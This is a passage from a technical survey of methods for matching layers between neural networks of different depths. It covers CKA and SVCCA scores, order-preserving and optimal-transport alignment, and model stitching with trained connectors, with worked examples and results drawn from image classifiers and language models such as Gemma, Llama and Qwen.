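where $p_X$ and $p_Y$ are the widths. With the widths of the two Gemma models, this comes to 0.74 for 1,000 inputs, 0.22 for 10,000 and 0.03 for 100,000. Real activations vary mostly along far fewer directions, which makes the inflation smaller. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024), linear CKA between vision models settled at about 10,000 images, while a version with a narrow RBF kernel needed 30,000.

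Inflation depends on how many directions a layer effectively uses, which presumably changes through the model, so it probably raises some cells of a layer map more than others. Two papers correct for inflation in different ways. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) proposes a debiased CKA. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) uses an estimator that sets the diagonals of the $n \times n$ tables to zero, so that an input's dot product with itself no longer counts, and adds up the results over small batches to save memory.

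Gröger and colleagues prefer a remedy that works for any score. Keep $X$ fixed, shuffle the rows of $Y$ so that the inputs no longer correspond, and compute the score again. After $K$ shuffles, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{shuffled scores} \ge \text{real score}\}}{K+1}.$$

A high percentile of the shuffled scores then becomes the new zero, and the scale stretches so that 1 stays at 1. They also point out that the best score in a matrix rises with the number of cells, even for unrelated models, so deeper models can look more alike because there are more pairs to search. To correct for this, they take the maximum over the whole matrix after every shuffle and compare the real maximum with the shuffled maxima. When they applied both corrections to earlier evidence that vision and language models converge as they grow, the trend largely vanished for CKA-type scores but survived for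 mutual nearest neighbours, whose baseline does not depend on width. Raw CKA scores from two pairs of models of different sizes are therefore not directly comparable.

### A test with a known answer

Kornblith and colleagues proposed testing similarity measures on copies of the same network trained from different random starts. For each layer of one copy, they found the most similar layer of another copy and counted how often it was in the same position. They used ten copies of a 10-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small labelled images. They left out each network's output layer, so a guess would be right about 11% of the time. Linear CKA found the right layer 99.3% of the time. SVCCA found it 9.9% of the time when they averaged the correlations and 15.1% when they averaged the squares.

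This result made CKA the standard choice, but Kornblith and colleagues got a different outcome when they ran the test on transformers. They trained ten translation models and compared the 12 encoder sublayers (counting attention and feed-forward blocks separately), using 75,804 tokens from 3,000 sentences. The table gives the scores for activations read after each block's output is added to the residual stream.

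| Score | Convolutional networks | Transformers, residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 99.3% | 73.6% |
| CKA, RBF kernel of medium width | 99.1% | 98.1% |
| SVCCA, mean correlation | 9.9% | 75.9% |
| SVCCA, mean squared correlation | 15.1% | 84.7% |
| Plain CCA, mean squared correlation | 10.6% | 95.2% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% | 36.9% |

On the residual stream, linear CKA did slightly worse than SVCCA. Its score also depended on where the activation was read, and it reached 95.6% just after a rescaling step inside the block. The RBF kernel's score depended on its width, and a narrower kernel scored 76.2% on the residual stream. With 75,804 tokens, the canonical correlation methods no longer had too few inputs, which may explain most of their recovery.

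Later tests also found CKA less dependable on transformers. Consistent with this, Balogh and Jelasity's hit rate was much lower for a vision transformer than for a convolutional network. Ding and colleagues compared pairs of BERT models that differed only in their random initialization. CKA could distinguish layer 7 of one model from layers 4 and 10 of the other, and Procrustes could distinguish layers four or five apart. By PWCCA, the two layer 7s were further from each other than layer 7 was from any other layer of its own model. Ding and colleagues also checked how well each score tracked differences in what probes could read from the layers. Procrustes did consistently well, CKA and PWCCA each failed in some cases, and on some tasks no score did better than chance.

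Even a good similarity measure can't identify a single matching layer when several are nearly the same. Kornblith and colleagues repeated the layers of a convolutional network up to eight times. In the deepest version, more than half of the layers were very similar to the last one, and the accuracy of classifiers trained on successive layers stopped improving less than halfway through the network. Choosing which of these similar layers best matches a shallower network's final layer would be more or less arbitrary. With moderate increases in depth, however, CKA showed new layers appearing between the old ones, much as in the "stretched" Qwen models that Csordás and colleagues studied.

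### Best match and order-preserving alignment

The simplest way to get a layer map from the matrix is to take the highest score in each row, as Chen and colleagues did with SVCCA. But this matches each layer independently, so several layers may be matched to the same partner, and a later layer may be matched to an earlier partner than the layer before it. The map can also change if one starts from the other model and takes the highest score in each column.

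The table below compares a shallow network with layers B1 to B3 and a deep one with layers A1 to A5. Each cell is the cost for one pair of layers, for example 1 minus CKA, so lower is better.

| | A1 | A2 | A3 | A4 | A5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| B2 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| B3 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Best match maps B1 to A1, B2 to A4 and B3 to A3, at a total cost of 0.4. No map has a lower total cost, but this one reverses the order of B2 and B3, since A3 comes before A4. The reversal may reflect a real feature of the networks, but such reversals are probably more often due to noise in nearly equal scores. Here, B3's costs for A3 and A5 differ by only 0.1.

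Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) rule out such reversals. In *On Cross-Layer Alignment for Model Fusion of Heterogeneous Neural Networks*, they wanted to merge two image networks of different depths into one, so they had to decide which layers to merge. Their strictly increasing map $a$ assigns each of the $n$ layers of the shallow network to one of the $m$ layers of the deep one. It sends the first layer to the first and the last to the last, because these layers tend to matter most for performance. Among all such maps, they look for the one with the lowest total dissimilarity $\sum_i C_{a(i),i}$, where $C_{j,i}$ is 1 minus the linear CKA between deep layer $j$ and shallow layer $i$.

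For the Gemma pair there are about 63 billion maps of this kind, far too many to try one by one. Dynamic programming finds the best by solving small versions of the problem and building on them. Let $S(i,j)$ be the lowest cost of matching the first $i$ shallow layers using only the first $j$ deep layers. Either deep layer $j$ stays unmatched, or it goes with shallow layer $i$, so

$$S(i,j) = \min\{\,S(i,j-1),\; S(i-1,j-1) + C_{j,i}\,\}.$$

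In the example, B1 must be matched to A1, so the top row of the new table is 0.1 throughout. The recursion gives the other rows.

| $S$ | A1 | A2 | A3 | A4 | A5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| B2 | – | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| B3 | – | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

The entry for B2 and A4, for instance, is 0.3, the smaller of 0.4 (leaving A4 unmatched) and 0.1 + 0.2 (matching it). The bottom right entry, 0.5, is the lowest total for a map that keeps the layers in order, and tracing back how it arose gives the map. Matching B3 to A5 added 0.2 to the 0.3 for B2 and A4, which came from matching those two layers. The map is therefore 1, 4, 5. Relative depth puts the three layers at 1.7, 3.3 and 5, which round down to 1, 3, 5, for a total of 0.6. (Rounding to the nearest layer gives 2, 3, 5 and a total of 0.8.) The total for the map that keeps the order is 0.1 higher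 than for best match, but still lower than for relative depth.

Once the costs are known, the procedure fills only $m \times n$ cells, or 1,092 for the Gemma pair. For convolutional networks, Nguyen and colleagues split the layers into stages and align each stage separately, so that a convolutional layer is never matched with a fully connected one. Each layer of the shallower network gets exactly one partner, so 16 of Gemma-2-9B's 42 layers would have none. The method also forces the matches to be in order, so only the pattern of scores in the matrix, not an orderly map, can show that the two networks go through their stages in the same order.

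A 2026 variant allows unmatched layers in both networks. Bhattacharya, Kalsariya and Manwani (2026), in *Training-Free Cross-Architecture Merging for Graph Neural Networks*, merge networks that process graphs, such as networks of citations between papers. They maximise similarity instead of minimising cost, and use

$$D(i,j) = S_{ij} + \max\{\,D(i-1,j-1),\; D(i-1,j) - \gamma\,\delta_{ij},\; D(i,j-1) - \gamma\,\delta_{ij}\,\},$$

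where $S_{ij}$ is now the linear CKA between layer $i$ of one network and layer $j$ of the other, and $\delta_{ij} = |i/L_A - j/L_B|$ is their difference in relative depth. A diagonal step matches two layers, and a sideways step skips a layer at a price of $\gamma\,\delta_{ij}$. The path must begin at the two inputs and end at the two last layers before the output. The relative-depth rule thus enters as a preference that strong scores can override.

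Sideways steps in the recursion also add a similarity score, so a detour can score higher than a direct step. Between two four-layer networks, going from cell (1,1) to cell (2,2) through (1,2) adds $S_{12}$ for a penalty of only $\gamma/4$. If $S_{12}$ is 0.8, the detour scores higher unless $\gamma$ is above 3.2, and it leaves layer 2 without a match. The number of matches therefore depends on $\gamma$.

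The variant was tested only on networks with two or three layers, so the results are weak evidence about deep models. On one citation dataset, merging two types of network with two layers each kept 90% of the specialist accuracy of whichever parent fared worse after the merge. When one network had two layers and the other three, the figure was 37%. For another pair of types, the figures were 89% with equal depths and 94% with unequal depths, so the loss may have more to do with the kinds of layer than with their alignment.

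### Spreading each layer over several

Sudakov and colleagues' results suggested that a target layer often draws on several neighbouring source layers. Optimal transport can represent such many-to-one matches. It treats each layer as holding an amount of material to move to the layers of the other network, and finds the plan that minimises the total dissimilarity between matched layers. Shah and Khosla (2025), in *Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport*, use optimal transport at two levels.

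For every pair of layers, one from each network, the method finds the matching of neurons with the lowest total cost, where a match has a high cost if the two neurons respond differently to the same inputs. A neuron can be split between several partners, so the layers can have different widths. The total for each pair becomes its entry $C_{\ell m}$ in a cost matrix. The layer plan $P$ then minimises $\sum_{\ell m} C_{\ell m} P_{\ell m}$, subject to each of the $L$ layers of one network sending out a total weight of $1/L$ and each of the $M$ layers of the other receiving $1/M$. If the depths are equal, the best plan matches layers one-to-one, and otherwise it has to split some layers between several partners.

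In the layer step, each of the three shallow layers sends out a third, and each of the five deep layers must receive a fifth, so no deep layer goes unused. With the costs above, the lowest-cost plan sends 60% of B1 to A1 and 40% to A2. B2 sends 60% to A4 and 20% each to A2 and A3, while B3 sends 60% to A5 and 40% to A3. The plan runs roughly from early to late, although the method doesn't require it. Its cost per shallow layer equals that of the relative-depth map. This plan isn't strictly ordered either, because B3 still sends part of its share to its low-cost match A3, while B2 sends most of its share to the later layer A4.

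To test a plan, Shah and Khosla reconstructed each layer of one network from the layers assigned to it and correlated the result with the true activations on held-out inputs. For language models, they averaged token activations over each of 2,552 prompts and compared models from Meta's Llama 3.2 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 families. They also ran a control that shuffled the layer plan but kept the neuron matching.

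| Models | Transport plan | Shuffled layer plan | Best match per layer | Linear regression, best match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B and Llama 3B | 0.558 | 0.510 | 0.505 | 0.737 |
| Qwen 0.5B and Qwen 3B | 0.510 | 0.494 | 0.477 | 0.848 |
| Qwen 0.5B and Llama 1B | 0.522 | 0.500 | 0.511 | 0.848 |
| Qwen 0.5B and Llama 3B | 0.531 | 0.513 | 0.524 | 0.694 |
| Llama 1B and Qwen 3B | 0.432 | 0.411 | 0.380 | 0.841 |
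| Llama 3B and Qwen 3B | 0.383 | 0.374 | 0.346 | 0.784 |

The transport plan beat best match on all six pairs, which Shah and Khosla attribute to its global consistency and its use of several layers. But the shuffled plan also beat best match on four of the six, and the real plan was ahead of it by only 0.009 to 0.048. Much of the advantage therefore seems to come from blending several layers rather than from finding the right ones. Ordinary linear regression from the best single layer reconstructed activations far better than any of the transport methods. That comparison isn't quite fair, because regression can mix neurons freely, but it is the relevant one for anyone who plans to fit a linear activation map.

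Transport produces more orderly layer maps than best match or regression. Shah and Khosla score each plan by how close its shipments lie to the diagonal in relative depth. A score of 1 means exactly on the diagonal, and an even spread over all layers scores about two thirds. The six transport plans scored between 0.83 and 0.96. Best match scored between 0.59 and 0.93, and four of its six maps were no closer to the diagonal than an even spread. The regressions reconstructed well but did not produce an orderly map either. When almost any layer can predict a given layer fairly well, the best predictor is not a reliable guide to that layer's position.

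Their results on vision transformers depend heavily on rotation. The neuron matching compares single neurons, so two layers with the same geometry look different if one is rotated. On ten pairs of vision models and 20,000 images, the plain method beat best match on only five pairs. With an added step that rotates one layer to fit the other, it won on all ten, with scores of 0.58 to 0.85 against 0.28 to 0.60. Blending layers contributed little, since keeping only each layer's top partner gave nearly the same scores. The full rotation step took too much compute to run on the language models. Their residual streams have no preferred coordinates either, so the results in the table probably understate what transport could do.

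In brain scans the right answer is largely known in advance, because the visual areas of one person's cortex correspond to those in another's. Shah and Khosla took recordings of four people looking at the same 1,000 pictures and treated seven visual regions as layers and the measured points in each region as neurons. Transport matched every region to its counterpart in all six pairs of people. Best match came close, with diagonal scores of 0.93 to 0.98, and reconstructed held-out responses equally well or very slightly better. With seven regions on each side the plan had to be one-to-one, so this test confirms the benefit of a global match but not of splitting layers.

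Comparing every pair of layers takes considerable computing time, because each pair needs its own neuron matching and the time grows with the cube of the width. Sampling neurons is a workable way to reduce the computation. In a trial with Qwen 0.5B and Llama 1B, using a random tenth of Llama's neurons still gave a reconstruction score of nearly 0.5 with the rotation step.

### Measured matches against the relative-depth rule

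The relative-depth rule was two layers off from the matches Chen and colleagues measured for Pythia and GPT-2, but close for Gemma. To find those matches, they picked a layer of the smaller model more or less arbitrarily, computed SVCCA between it and every layer of the larger model on a small sample of tokens, and took the layer with the highest score. They wanted to convert one layer into another with a linear map, and they chose SVCCA because it takes little compute and bears directly on how well such a map can work.

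The Pythia and GPT-2 source layers are both exactly halfway through their models, but their matches are 0.33 and 0.42 of the way through the larger models. For Gemma, the source layer and its match are at nearly the same relative depth, 0.77 and 0.79.

Layer numbering does not explain the misses. Chen and colleagues read activations before each layer and describe the point before layer 3 of Pythia-70M as the point after layer 2. Their numbers therefore count completed layers, as the rule requires. A two-layer miss is a sixth of Pythia-160M's depth but a twelfth of GPT-2 medium's, so it matters more in the shallower model.

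Both misses fall on the early side, as expected if the early layers of different models match almost one to one and the stretching comes later, which is what Wolfram and Schein found. Pure one-to-one matching would give layers 3 and 6, which is off by one for Pythia but by four for GPT-2. The measured match for GPT-2 lies between the two rules' predictions.

The SVCCA choices may be wrong. On Kornblith and colleagues' transformers, where the right answer was known, SVCCA missed it in 15% to 24% of cases on the residual stream, even though the two models had the same design. A small sample of tokens makes errors more likely, particularly for Gemma, whose layers are thousands of dimensions wide. The position of the maximum also doesn't show how far the other layers scored below it. If layer 12 of GPT-2 medium scored almost as high as layer 10, the rule would have been good enough. The difference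 matters only if it affects the activation map. A linear map takes little compute to fit, so one can be fitted at each layer and the two compared on text that neither fit has used.

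## Joining two networks with a trained stitching layer

A linear map between two layers may fit well and still produce activations that the target model cannot use. Model stitching tests for this problem by joining parts of the two networks with a small trained connector and running them as one. To find a layer's counterpart, one could try every layer of the target model and keep the one at which the joined network performs best. Researchers have tested this almost entirely on image classifiers, and the most common form of stitching was a poor way to find corresponding layers.

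### The procedure and its origin

Write $f_{\le i}$ for the source model's layers up to and including layer $i$, and $g_{>j}$ for the target model's layers after layer $j$. The joined network is

$$h(x) = g_{>j}\bigl(T(f_{\le i}(x))\bigr),$$

where $T$ is the stitching layer. Both networks stay frozen, so training changes only $T$. The score is usually the joined network's accuracy on test data divided by the target model's own accuracy. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak, in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, use the difference in error instead, which they call the stitching penalty. A penalty of 3% has a plain meaning (replacing the target model's first layers costs three points of accuracy), whereas it is hard to say what separates a CKA of 0.9 from one of 0.8. The penalty can also be negative, if the borrowed layers improve the result.

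Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, introduced the stitching layer to test whether two image networks with very different parameters capture different information or only look different. They called the joined networks "Franken-CNNs". In 2021 two groups independently turned the idea into a measure of similarity. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak found that networks of the same design but different random starts could exchange their first layers with error rising by at most about three points. The increase stayed within about five points when one network had learned from labelled images and the other mostly from unlabelled ones. Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021), in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, tried three convolutional designs and found no layer at which the joined network's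 performance collapsed. Their worst case kept 80% of the target model's accuracy. But both groups joined networks at corresponding points, so neither result shows whether stitching can distinguish matching layers from mismatched ones.

### Why the connector must be weak

A sufficiently flexible connector could learn to do the recognition itself, and the score would then measure the connector rather than the source layer. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak place stitching between using no connector and retraining all the target model's remaining layers. Without a connector, even two networks that are identical except for the order of their neurons would not work together. Retraining all the remaining layers can give good accuracy even on top of an untrained network.

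The usual compromise is a single affine map, $T(h) = Mh + b$. The same map applies to every token in a transformer, or every position in a convolutional network, so the connector cannot combine information from different places. Despite this limit, it can have many parameters. Between the two Gemma models, $M$ would have 2,304 × 3,584 entries, or about 8.3 million.

Researchers check the connector by using an untrained network as the source. Any accuracy the joined network then reaches comes from the connector, the target model's layers and whatever information about the input survives the random layers. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak found a large drop in accuracy in this test, especially at later layers. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment*, a 2025 theory paper, proposes the same comparison as a measure of "unwanted learning". The check is weakest for early layers, because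 a couple of random layers hardly scramble an image. The connector can undo them and pass usable input to an early layer of the target model, so a good score between two early layers is weaker evidence of similarity.

Another control joins a network to itself at the same depth, which shows how much performance is lost by joining even when the layers match. *What the Primary Lund Plane Omits* (2026) used it for two transformers that classify jets, the sprays of particles that collider experiments produce. The connector passed on a single summary vector, but the receiving layers had learned to use a whole sequence of tokens. Networks joined to themselves kept between 29% and 99% of their normal performance, depending on depth. A score of 60% between two different networks could therefore be excellent at one depth and poor at another, so the paper compared each score with the self-joined score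 at the same depth.

The two layers can have different widths, because $M$ can be rectangular. In convolutional networks, the layers can also differ in the size of their image grids, so the connector has to resize the grid. Balogh and Jelasity interpolate between neighbouring positions. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, shrink a grid with a wider filter and enlarge it by copying each position several times. Shrinking loses information but copying does not, so resizing can favour one direction of stitching over the other. Language models that share a tokenizer don't need this resizing, because their tokens match one to one.

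Some practical uses of stitching skip the search for the best layers. *Sharing Knowledge without Sharing Data* (2025) joins networks that learned from separate datasets, and decides where to join them by scoring each pair of layers as

$$S(a,b) = 1 - c\,\bigl(p(a) - p(b)\bigr)^2,$$

where $p$ is a layer's progress through its network and $c$ is a constant. Pairs that no suitable connector can join get −1. This is the relative-depth rule in another form, so good results from such a network cannot show that the rule found the best layers.

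### Two ways to train the connector

Task-loss stitching trains the connector on labelled examples, so that the joined network does its job as well as possible:

$$T_{\text{task}} = \arg\min_T\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\;\mathcal{L}\bigl(g_{>j}(T(f_{\le i}(x))),\,y\bigr),$$

where $y$ is the correct answer for input $x$ and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss for the task. A variant replaces $y$ with the target model's own output. Csiszárik and colleagues found that the two versions gave closely correlated results, though later work found cases where they part ways.

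Direct matching ignores the task and fits the connector to the target model's own activations:

$$T_{\text{direct}} = \arg\min_T\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\;\bigl\lVert T(f_{\le i}(x)) - g_{\le j}(x)\bigr\rVert.$$

For an affine connector this is ordinary least squares, which has an exact solution, and Balogh and Jelasity computed it from just 100 images. The resulting activation map gives two scores. The distance that remains after the fit describes structure, and the accuracy of the joined network with this connector describes function.

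A small example shows how the objectives differ. Suppose a layer of the target model holds two numbers for each photo. One is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs. The other is the photo's brightness, which averages 0, varies as much as the first number and is unrelated to the animal. The target model's later layers use only the sign of the first number. The source layer is late in its own network, and it still encodes the animal but no longer encodes the brightness.

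Direct matching sends every cat to (1, 0) and every dog to (−1, 0). The joined network is always right, but the stitched activations lack half of the target layer's variance, which accounts for their remaining distance from the real ones. Task-loss stitching might send cats to (50, 30) and dogs to (−50, 30), and the joined network would still always be right, although real photos never produce those values in the target layer. The usual classification loss encourages extreme values, because it keeps falling as the network becomes more confident in correct answers.

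Task-loss stitching did well on accuracy but much worse at finding matching layers. In Csiszárik and colleagues' experiments, it came close to perfect relative accuracy on a 20-layer ResNet, while direct matching collapsed at several layers. Direct matching minimizes a distance that counts errors in every direction equally, even if the later layers don't depend on some of those directions. The same researchers found that the directions with the most variance are not necessarily the ones with the most useful information, so a connector can be close in distance and still lose information that matters. (CKA has a similar weakness.) Task-loss stitching avoids this problem because it trains the connector to preserve what the later layers need.

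### A triangle where a diagonal should be

Hernandez and colleagues extended stitching to layers at different positions in networks of different depth. They used small ResNets with four stages of one or two blocks each, which gives 16 possible designs with 10 to 18 layers. They trained each design on CIFAR-10 to an accuracy above 90%. Then they stitched all 256 ordered pairs, joining every block of the source network to every block of the target network.

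They expected a diagonal, with each source layer having one clear counterpart and perhaps a few similar neighbours. Instead, each source layer could replace nearly every target layer that came before it in relative depth. If the source layer is block $i$ of $I$ and the target layer is block $j$ of $J$, the joined network was accurate whenever

$$\frac{j}{J} \le \frac{i}{I}.$$

This makes a triangle in the matrix of scores, and accuracy inside it was near 90%. Connectors from untrained networks scored low almost everywhere, so the high accuracy was not simply due to the connectors being too powerful. The same triangle appeared between ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 in both directions. These two networks differ much more in depth, which made it clear that a block's relative position matters, not its number.

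If the two Gemma models behaved like this, layer 20 of the smaller one could replace any of roughly the first 32 layers of the larger one, so choosing the layer with the highest score would be nearly arbitrary. But the triangle's edge lies along the line of equal relative depth, so the point where accuracy begins to fall might still identify the matching layer. Hernandez and colleagues mention the role of relative depth as something to explore, but most of their networks were too similar in depth to test it well.

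A fairly natural explanation for the triangle is that joining an early source layer to a late target layer skips some of the processing, which a single linear map can't make up for. Joining a late source layer to an early target layer instead repeats some of the processing, which may do little harm.

Hernandez and colleagues consider two explanations. The first is that the usual picture of what layers keep and discard is wrong or incomplete. Networks may preserve most of the detail in an image throughout, or they may discard detail until only the class is left, in which case the connector only has to pass on the class. The second, which they call the hacking hypothesis, is that the connector produces activations unlike any that normally occur in the target network, but that happen to lead it to the right answer.

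To test the hacking hypothesis, they trained a second set of connectors by direct matching and compared how far each kind's outputs were from the target network's true activations. If the hypothesis were true, the task-loss connectors' error should have been many orders of magnitude larger than that of the directly matched connectors. It was usually larger, but not consistently by that much. Averaged over all pairs of layers, it was about 1.7, 2.4, 2.8 and 1,000 times as large in the four reported sets of results. They concluded that the test was inconclusive.

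Two further checks were also inconclusive. The directly matched connectors didn't reach high accuracy even after 30 passes through the training data, compared with four for the task-loss connectors. Hernandez and colleagues think this is because direct matching doesn't identify the few directions that matter for the task. They also stitched intermediate layers back into the network's first layer to produce images. The images gradually lost detail with depth, but the researchers saw no other pattern. This fits the idea that layers discard detail but doesn't rule out hacking.

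### Failing to recognise the same layer

Balogh and Jelasity ran a stricter test, in which the correct answer is known. They joined a network to itself at every pair of layers and checked how often each layer's best match was the layer itself. They used ten copies of ResNet-18 and ten of a small vision transformer, trained to classify CIFAR-10 images. They also ran Kornblith and colleagues' test, which looks for the layer in the same position in another copy. Guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time for the ResNet, which has eight blocks, and 8.3% for the transformer, which has twelve.

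| Score | Itself, ResNet-18 | Itself, transformer | Same position in another copy, ResNet-18 | Same position in another copy, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-loss stitching | 63.75% | 24.17% | 35.28% | 10.00% |
| Direct matching, accuracy | 100% | 100% | 66.39% | 11.85% |
| Direct matching, distance | 100% | 100% | 92.50% | 25.19% |
| Linear CKA | 100% | 100% | 96.11% | 34.81% |
| Procrustes distance | 100% | 100% | 19.17% | 18.33% |

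In the transformer, task-loss stitching rated a layer as more similar to some other layer than to itself about three quarters of the time. This is odd because training started from the direct-matching solution, which for a layer joined to itself is a connector that changes nothing. Training therefore moved away from a perfect match. Most likely, many layer pairs reached nearly the same accuracy, and small differences determined which layer ranked as most similar.

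Between copies of the transformer, task-loss stitching did barely better than guessing, and no other method did well. Replacing task-loss stitching with direct matching therefore solves the problem for ResNets but only partly solves it for transformers, the type of network most language models use.

Balogh and Jelasity's explanation is close to the hacking hypothesis. They suspected that training on the task pushes the connector's output out of distribution, meaning away from the activations the target layer normally holds. To check, they trained a detector network for each target layer, using genuine activations from that layer and activations for unrelated images. They then scored how well each detector could separate genuine activations from the connector's output, where 0.5 means it can't tell them apart and 1 means it always can.

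With task-loss stitching, many layer pairs had detection scores close to 1, even though most of the joined networks were very accurate. The main exceptions were early layers joined to themselves or to the same layer in another copy of the network. In the transformer, even layers in the same position often produced detectable activations. With direct matching, the joined network was accurate only when its activations looked genuine. Balogh and Jelasity found the same pattern in a ResNet whose grid stays the same size throughout, which they built to check whether resizing was the cause.

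This is much stronger evidence for hacking than Hernandez and colleagues' comparison of distances, though it comes from small image classifiers. It also suggests that two networks may work well together because the stitching layer has learned to produce inputs that the second network happens to handle correctly, even if their layers have little in common.

In Ding and colleagues' test, the accuracy of the directly matched network tracked what probes can read from the layers better than the remaining distance did. Across three image datasets and both types of network, that accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.89 to 0.98 with the differences in probe accuracy. The correlation for distance was between 0.41 and 0.80 in transformers, and was not statistically significant for ResNets on ImageNet. Distance is still better at picking out a ResNet's matching layer.

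### Noise that stitches

Smith and colleagues' stitching of the network that recognised only colours into a digit classifier suggests that two layers can be stitched successfully without holding similar information. They then replaced the source network with synthetic data. They generated a random vector for each class, added noise to create thousands of examples around it, and trained a connector to feed these into a 50-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet. The ResNet classifies 76.1% of real images correctly. Its accuracy on the synthetic examples was below 5% at the two earliest joining points, 96.6% at the third and 100% at the last three.

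They also joined the first part of an ImageNet classifier to the last part of a network that identifies ten bird species from spectrograms of their songs. The connector learned to assign ten kinds of photo to the ten bird classes. At the last joining point, the joined network labelled 88.4% of the photos correctly, compared with 78.0% for the birdsong network on its own recordings. In another experiment, they joined a digit classifier to itself and trained the connector to shift every label by one, so that an image of a 7 was labelled as an 8. This also worked, especially at later layers, although the network represents a 7 and an 8 differently.

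Smith and colleagues think that stitching works in these cases, as it did with the colour patches, because the source activations fall into well-separated clusters. When they added more noise around the cluster centres, accuracy dropped. This would also help to explain the triangle. A classifier's late layers tend to group images by class, so by this account they should be easy to stitch into many places. (Smith and colleagues only joined networks of the same design at matching points, so they did not test this.)

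Smith and colleagues' results also undermine the idea that a negative stitching penalty identifies the better layer. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak considered such comparisons a major advantage of stitching over CKA. They had improved networks by replacing their first layers with those of networks that were wider or had trained for longer or on more data. But Smith and colleagues found two networks that each improved when they received the other's layers, at least at some joining points, and the two can't each be better than the other. Joining a network to itself could also raise its accuracy, so the connector must be doing some useful processing.

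### Three replies

One reply is to prefer direct matching, as Balogh and Jelasity do. It is fitted without the labels, so it isn't rewarded for producing strange activations that lead to the right answer. Its low accuracy in earlier experiments may be partly due to how it was fitted. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Model Stitching by Functional Latent Alignment*, argue that researchers often fit it on too few images and don't update the running averages that some networks use to rescale their activations. To make the comparison fairer, Athanasiadis and colleagues fitted it on the full training set.

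They then propose matching the target model's later layers too. If $h_l(x)$ is the joined network's activation at target layer $l$, the connector minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_x \sum_{l=j}^{k} C_l\,\frac{\lVert h_l(x) - g_{\le l}(x)\rVert}{\lVert g_{\le l}(x)\rVert},$$

where $k$ is the last layer before the classifier's output, and the weights $C_l$ add up to 1 and are equal by default. Putting all the weight on layer $j$ gives direct matching again, apart from a scaling factor. The later terms penalise an error if it grows into a large difference further on, and mostly ignore it if the later layers would have discarded it anyway. The sum leaves out the final output to give the connector less opportunity to exploit the task.

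In one test, every image carried a small marker that gave away its class. Neither network had seen the marker in training. Connectors trained on the task loss learned to use it and got worse on ordinary images. Connectors trained to match activations were less likely to do this, but still did when the two networks had little in common.

The triangle remained under the new objective. Athanasiadis and colleagues joined ResNet-18 networks at all 81 combinations of nine layers, and late source layers still fitted early target layers much better than early source layers fitted late target layers. The effect grew steadily as they included more of the later layers in the sum. They conclude that the imbalance is a property of the networks and not a side effect of training on labels. That may be too strong, because the layer just before the output already groups images largely by class, so matching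 it gives the connector much of the information in the labels. Both groups may also be right, since late layers may contain what early target layers need even if the activations the connector produces look nothing like genuine ones.

A simple fix for the imbalance is to stitch in both directions and average the two scores. If a late layer replaces an early one with 95% accuracy but the reverse gives only 30%, the average is about 63%, well below the score of a layer that fits in both directions. When Athanasiadis and colleagues joined a network to itself, averaging identified the matching layers accurately. It generally improved detection of matching layers across all the training methods and network designs they tried, with the smallest gain for direct matching, which was less imbalanced to begin with. Almudévar and Ortega use a stricter version of the same idea, requiring a good connector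 in both directions.

The third reply deals with Smith and colleagues' objection. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, the 2026 version of Athanasiadis and colleagues' work, also requires inputs that produce similar activations in one network to do so in the other. For each image, the method starts from random noise and adjusts it over 200 steps until the source network's activation at the joining layer nearly matches its activation for the original image. If the target network relies on the same information, it should also respond similarly to both images. For example, a network that uses only colour would respond the same way to a red 3 and a red patch, but a digit classifier would not.

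With this extra requirement, scores fell sharply for networks that relied on different information but had appeared compatible under ordinary stitching. Connectors also largely stopped exploiting the giveaway markers, unless they were trained on labels alone, in which case nothing in the training depends on how the target network responds to the altered image. In a test that joined a large vision transformer to itself and trained the connector to reproduce the network's own outputs, the method failed to find the connector that changes nothing. These tests joined networks at corresponding layers, so it remains open whether the stricter requirement would turn the triangle into a diagonal.

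### Using a stitched score to choose a layer

A high task-loss score shows that the source layer separates inputs well enough for the task, and that a linear map can put this separation into a form the target model's later layers can use. The two layers may still hold different features or be at different stages of their models' computation.

A low score can be more informative than a high one. Balogh and Jelasity note that task-loss stitching is a good way to show that two layers are *not* functionally similar, because the connector failed even though it did not have to match the layers' activations. But Smith and colleagues warn that training may have missed a connector that exists. Their noise failed at the two earliest joining points after 20 passes through the data with no tuning, and they suspect that slightly longer training might have been enough. It is therefore worth training a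 failed connector for longer, or from a different starting point, before ruling out a layer.

Direct matching in both directions, with a network joined to itself and an untrained network as controls, is better than task-loss stitching for finding a layer's counterpart. It also takes much less computation because it can reuse activations recorded once, whereas task-loss stitching has to run the target model's remaining layers at every training step, for every pair of layers. Balogh and Jelasity's whole study, which included about 40,000 connectors and many detectors and probes, took more than 1.5 years of GPU time, even though most of the networks were small. Covering every pair of layers between the two Gemma models in both directions would take 2,184 connectors.

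It is uncertain how far the failures carry over to language models. Most of the experiments used ten classes, so the connector needed to pass on very little information. Predicting the next token is a much richer task, so a crude connector should be less likely to succeed. But random noise still scored 100% on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes.

The joined network's accuracy also doesn't show whether a probe will transfer. In the cat and dog example, the joined network never makes a mistake, but a brightness probe built on the target layer would give the same reading for every photo that came through the connector, because the source layer no longer encodes brightness.

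## Fitting a linear map between two language models

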